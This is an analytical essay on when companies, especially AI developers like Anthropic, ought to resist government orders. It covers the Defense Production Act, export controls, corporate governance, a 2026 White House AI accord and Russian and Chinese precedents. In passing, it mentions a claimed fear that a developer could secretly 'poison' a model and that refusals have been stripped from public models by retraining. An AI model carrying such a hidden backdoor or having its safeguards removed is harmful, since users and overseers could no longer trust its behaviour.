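Apple's best argument in 2016 was that Congress had withheld the power to make phone makers open a locked phone whenever a judge issued a warrant. If Congress had responded to the San Bernardino attack by passing a law that granted this power, Apple would have lost that argument. Judging by Pew's poll at the time, the law might also have been popular.

The democratic objection is strong here. Elected legislators would have settled the question in public, a judge would have approved each search, and voters could have changed their minds later. Apple could still have campaigned for repeal, challenged the law under the Constitution or stopped selling phones in the United States. But if it had lost its appeals and gone on selling phones while defying the warrants, it would have put its own judgement above a properly made public decision.

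A company can still be right to refuse an order that is both legal and popular. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a policy with broad public support. A company that refused to hand over a list of its Japanese American customers would have been right, and few people today would object that its managers were unelected. Companies have a strong democratic reason to obey lawful orders, but a grave enough injustice outweighs it. Since every executive who disobeys will think the injustice grave, a company that refuses on these grounds should do so openly and accept the penalty, as conscientious objectors do.

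### An unlawful order

Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, but the government admitted that no statute authorised the order. A manufacturer of aircraft parts that kept using Claude for its payroll would have disobeyed the defence secretary without breaking any law. The democratic argument supports the manufacturer in this case, because elected legislators had never given Hegseth that power and obeying him would have helped him take it.

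A company often can't be sure whether an order is lawful when it receives it. The trade associations told the court that contractors had spent weeks trying to work out what the officials' social media posts required. Yahoo's lawyers seriously doubted that the surveillance directives of 2007 were lawful, but the judges found that they were. If a company's own legal opinion were enough to justify refusal, every order would be optional, so the company should normally ask a court to decide.

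Until a court rules, whether a firm should comply depends on which mistake would be easier to correct. A contractor that stops using Claude for a month can start again. But a company can't undo the harm once investigators have read a customer's emails, so it has a better reason to hold out for a ruling, as Yahoo did until April 2008. Even then, the company has to consider what harm the delay might do if the government is right about the danger.

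### A lawful order that harms only foreigners

Suppose the government uses a valid law to make an AI developer cut off service to a friendly country's hospitals and power companies until that country concedes a trade dispute. No American is harmed, and the policy may be popular at home. The export restrictions of June 2026 showed that officials can interrupt a service worldwide at very short notice, although they cited national security rather than trade.

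The democratic objection is weakest in this case. Companies are supposed to defer to elected officials because the people who live with a decision can vote out whoever made it. The patients in those hospitals can't vote in American elections, and foreigners abroad can seldom rely on the American Constitution in court. If a president's authority comes from the voters, it is hard to see why people who had no vote should accept his authority to harm them.

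The best answer is that the patients did not elect the developer's chief executive either. Their own government can protest, negotiate or retaliate on their behalf. Foreign policy also depends on governments being able to carry out their threats. If every company could exempt the customers it sympathised with, sanctions against a country that had invaded its neighbour might fail along with unjust ones. A company with large sales in the invading country would also be tempted to find a principle that justified continuing to sell there.

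This is a strong reason not to let companies run their own foreign policies. It does less to justify the order, because the president doesn't have the patients' consent either. The patients' government may also have little to bargain with, particularly if the country has no AI developer of its own and relies on foreign ones.

A company could answer much of the objection by limiting its refusal to challenging the order in court, warning the other country's government where the law allows, and asking for time for the hospitals to find another supplier. The Microsoft case offers a partial precedent, because Ireland told the American courts that it would consider a treaty request for the emails. The principle of subsidiarity, which the Catholic scholars used to oppose mass surveillance, also fits this approach. It holds that the smallest competent body closest to the people affected should make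 a decision, and the patients' own government is much closer to them than the White House or a company in California.

Such a refusal would give the patients' representatives time to act without the company taking over their role. If the courts upheld the order anyway and patients would die before the hospitals could switch, the reason to disobey would be to prevent those deaths. The company would still have to weigh what the order was meant to achieve, but the fact that Americans had elected the president would count for little against saving the patients.

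## What the record predicts for companies that control advanced AI

When Google and later Anthropic refused to sell on the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from their competitors. It would not have that option if one company's AI were far better than anyone else's. That company would have more bargaining power, but officials would also have a stronger reason to compel it.

### What decided the earlier disputes

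The effect of a refusal to sell depended largely on whether the government could find a substitute. In the disputes over compelled assistance, officials went to court mostly because only one company had what they needed, and they dropped the case against Apple once someone else could open the phone. A developer with an unmatched model would be in much the same position as Lavabit, even if it had only declined a contract. Pentagon staff reportedly kept using Mythos while the department was replacing Claude, which supports this comparison. But a lead in AI may last only months, so officials might prefer to wait for a rival to catch up.

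Legal compulsion had more consistent effects, because the companies that lost in court eventually obeyed. Companies that control advanced AI would probably obey too, since a more capable AI model would not protect their managers from fines or prison.

Publicity and access to a court helped companies gain time. Microsoft could argue in open court before complying, and it withheld its customer's emails for more than four years. Yahoo fought in secret and held out for six months. The government would probably classify much of its work with an AI model that no other company could match, so Yahoo's case is the better guide to how long that model's developer could hold out.

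Employees ended Google's work on Maven but have had less success since. Anthropic's staff might have more influence because there are so few of them. thezvi puts the number at about 5,300, or more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. But if the company's own models took over more of the research, managers would need them less.

The government could put pressure on Anthropic through the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic depends far more on that computing power than on federal contracts, which bring in little of its revenue. By November 2026 it had about $900.9 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to International Business Times UK. Its largest suppliers include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials could act through those companies without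 issuing a public order like Hegseth's, which a court could strike down. A company with a more advanced model would probably need even more computing power.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth's threat in February 2026 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's main section gives the president two powers. The first lets him put a government order ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second lets him make a company accept a contract it is able to fulfill, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean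 War, although Trump and Biden redirected medical supplies under the Act during the coronavirus pandemic.

Whether the government could use the second power to remove usage limits depends on what counts as the product. It could argue that Claude without the limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them, so officials would be demanding a new product. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

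Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage. The facts of Anthropic's case also help the government, because both limits were contract terms that the company could have removed without any engineering work.

Forcing a company to retrain its model would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could point out that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Judges might still want clearer permission from Congress, since the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. The company could also argue that its training choices are speech, a question the courts have not settled. Apple raised similar objections to writing GovtOS, but the FBI relied only on the All Writs Act. The Defense Production Act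 expressly authorises compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position.

Compelled work on AI would also be hard to check. An official can count the tanks a factory delivers, but can't easily tell whether reluctant engineers trained a model as well as they could have. The Pentagon has already claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model, and compelling the company's engineers to work is unlikely to make them more trustworthy.

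No court has ruled on these uses of the Defense Production Act because the government has never attempted them. A specialist quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that no administration had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Lawfare reported that Hegseth had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. When Trump invoked the Act over munitions in June, he used a section that lets manufacturers make voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A threat may also succeed before any court rules on it. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably comply under protest while asking a judge to suspend it.

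The power to compel expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The stopgap spending law of September 2026 moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). As of 30 November, Congress had not agreed on another extension of government funding (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A few parts of the Act never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the main compulsion section among them. A lapse might be brief, since Congress revived the Act in November 2025 after letting it expire that September.

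A longer-term bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would delete the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to consider an order necessary before issuing it. This change would protect a company with many competitors better than one whose model had no equal. The bill would also let agencies waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies, which might remove the exceptions that let a company reject an order.

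### Export controls, secret orders and government control

The government doesn't need a company's skill or goodwill to stop it from doing something. Officials can also check at once whether a company has obeyed an order like the export restrictions that interrupted Anthropic's service in June 2026. If foreign customers had no comparable AI to switch to, a threat to cut them off would give the government much more diplomatic leverage.

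A secret order for users' conversations would resemble Yahoo's case, in which the company could object but not warn anyone. It would be more serious if officials secretly asked a developer to change the model itself, for example so that it gave foreign ministries worse advice. It isn't clear what law would authorise this. Outside researchers might notice that the answers had changed but would have trouble finding out why.

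Some proposals would bring the laboratories closer to the state. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It wanted the government to offer leading AI companies long-term contracts and give the project top priority for supplies. Supporters can reasonably argue that elected officials should control a technology that might decide a war. The commission did not propose nationalising the companies, but a company that did most of its work for such a programme could hardly refuse its main customer. The government can also buy shares. Under one part of the Defense Production Act, the House bill would limit the government's stake in any company to less than 15 per cent, which is enough for influence but not control.

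### Ways to make a commitment hold

A contract is the simplest way to record a limit, and a court can enforce it. But the government can refuse to sign, interpret the words in its own favour or classify the evidence of a breach.

Limits trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use, even on a classified network. The government, like any buyer, can test for these limits and reject the model. It can also treat them as a security risk, an approach the D.C. Circuit accepted. If it obtained the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, its own engineers could retrain the model to remove the limits. Researchers have often removed refusals from publicly available models with little extra training.

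A company has the strongest defence against an order when it is technically unable to comply. Apple strengthened its position in this way in 2014, when it redesigned its phones so that it could no longer bypass their passcodes. AI developers can seldom copy this directly, because a model normally has to read a question to answer it. They could instead copy the arrangement for Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter or switch off once the Pentagon had installed it. If a foreign health service ran a model on its own computers on the same terms, the developer could not obey an order to cut off the service's access. The developer's home government could still prohibit the delivery or block later updates. The developer would also be unable to stop the health service from misusing the model.

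Anthropic has tried to bind itself through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance investors' interests against a wider public good. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by five trustees with no financial stake in the shares they vote, can elect most of the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three of the seven seats and the other shareholders, dominated by the founders, fill three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to thezvi.

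This structure protects managers from investors much better than from the government. If a director the trustees elected puts profit before safety, they can vote to remove that director, but they can't excuse the company from a lawful order. Officials could also damage the business until the trustees or founders decided that giving in would serve humanity better than continuing to refuse. The company's purpose is broad enough to justify either choice.

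Operating in several countries gives a company less protection from its own government than it seems to. The CLOUD Act covers data that American companies keep abroad, and a foreign subsidiary generally has to do what its parent tells it. An independent foreign company with its own copy of the model, its own staff and its own chips would be much harder for Washington to reach. Washington could still deny that company newer models and chips, and the company would be subject to its own home government.

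### What public shareholders change at Anthropic

Anthropic's new shareholders can't vote out its managers. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public investors have "zero voice". If the Pentagon repeated its February 2026 demand, these shareholders could not force the company to accept.

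Shareholders could still sell their shares or sue, and an official can now reduce Anthropic's market value with a social media post. A lower share price would hurt employees who own shares and make it harder for the company to raise money. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its share sale, but its computing commitments are several times larger. A long dispute that frightened investors could therefore threaten the company's ability to build new models.

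A stock market listing also helps outsiders, because securities law makes a listed company disclose important contracts and risks. Anthropic would therefore find it harder to hide a large concession to the government, unless the concession was classified. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test of the company's public purpose to come when pursuing it is expensive. The listing probably makes another costly refusal somewhat less likely, but the founders' votes leave the decision with mostly the same people who made it last time.

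That will change when most of the founders have left and their special share expires. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's influence would grow, and the company's response to the government would depend on trustees who may have had no part in the 2026 dispute.

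### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, Dario Amodei signed an agreement with President Trump. The leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four safeguards that companies developing the most advanced models should adopt:

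- internal controls on dangerous capabilities, including unintended hacking by the models;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no government auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended the meeting without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

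The companies gave up little by signing, and refusing would have looked bad, so the accord is weak evidence of their loyalties. It is better evidence of how they and the government now deal with each other. The same administration was excluding Anthropic from military work, discussing Mythos with the company and trusting it to supervise its own safety. Officials seem to bargain over each issue separately, and neither side can risk a complete break.

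The accord's reported terms all concern what companies and their models might do wrong. None restricts what the government may do with AI, which was the subject of the dispute with Anthropic. In a future dispute, the outside auditors might still notice if a company weakened its safeguards under government pressure, but existing secrecy rules, which the accord does not change, might not let them tell anyone.

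### VKontakte and Ant Group

Two foreign cases provide a rough check on the American record. Pavel Durov, the founder of the Russian social network VKontakte, said that in December 2013 Russia's security service demanded personal data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups. He refused. Because he was protecting foreigners from his own government, this was a clearer case of independent loyalty than any of the seven American disputes. By April 2014 he had sold his shares, lost his position as chief executive and left the country. Later that year, an internet group controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, took full ownership of the company.

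In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which was to raise at least $34 billion. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. The regulators had a serious concern about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Ma had not refused an order, so the case shows only what can happen to those who displease a government.

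Ant's payment service had hundreds of millions of users and would have been very hard to replace, but that did not protect Ma. In both Russia and China, the service survived and the person who had controlled it lost his power. In 2026 the American government instead excluded Anthropic's product and left the company's owners alone. If the government could not do without the product, it might be more tempted to change who controls the company, although American courts would make that much harder than it was in Russia or China.

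### Predictions and how they could fail

Seven American disputes can't support a precise forecast. Outsiders know about them partly because they were unusual. Most concerned phones or emails, and none involved a company as powerful as the owner of an unmatched AI might be. Such a company might be able to resist in ways Apple couldn't, such as by threatening to withdraw a system that the government's computer security depended on.

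The cases are more useful for showing how governments and companies put pressure on each other than for estimating how often each outcome occurs, so the predictions below rely more on those methods of pressure. The Russian and Chinese examples suggest that a determined home government is usually stronger. The second prediction is the least certain because Mythos is the only close example.

| If this happens | Probable result | What would refute it |
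|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses a sale, and rivals have comparable AI | The government moves the work to rivals within about a year | Officials accept the limit, or give up the use, because nobody suitable will sell without it |
| A developer refuses a sale, and no rival comes close | Officials keep using the model while they bargain with the company or try to compel it | They stop using the model for a year and try neither |
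| A president uses the Defense Production Act to remove contract limits | The developer supplies the model under protest and sues | It withholds the model while the order is in force |
| The government orders a developer to cut off foreign customers | It complies within days and then argues for a reversal | It goes on serving them without a court's permission |
| A developer loses its last appeal | It obeys, even if most of the people harmed are foreigners | It disobeys and accepts the punishment |
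| The government makes a demand in secret | The developer resists less than it would in public | Unsealed files show that it fought secret demands just as hard |

Outsiders could check most of these predictions within months. Checking the one about secret demands could take years, just as Yahoo's case took years to become public.
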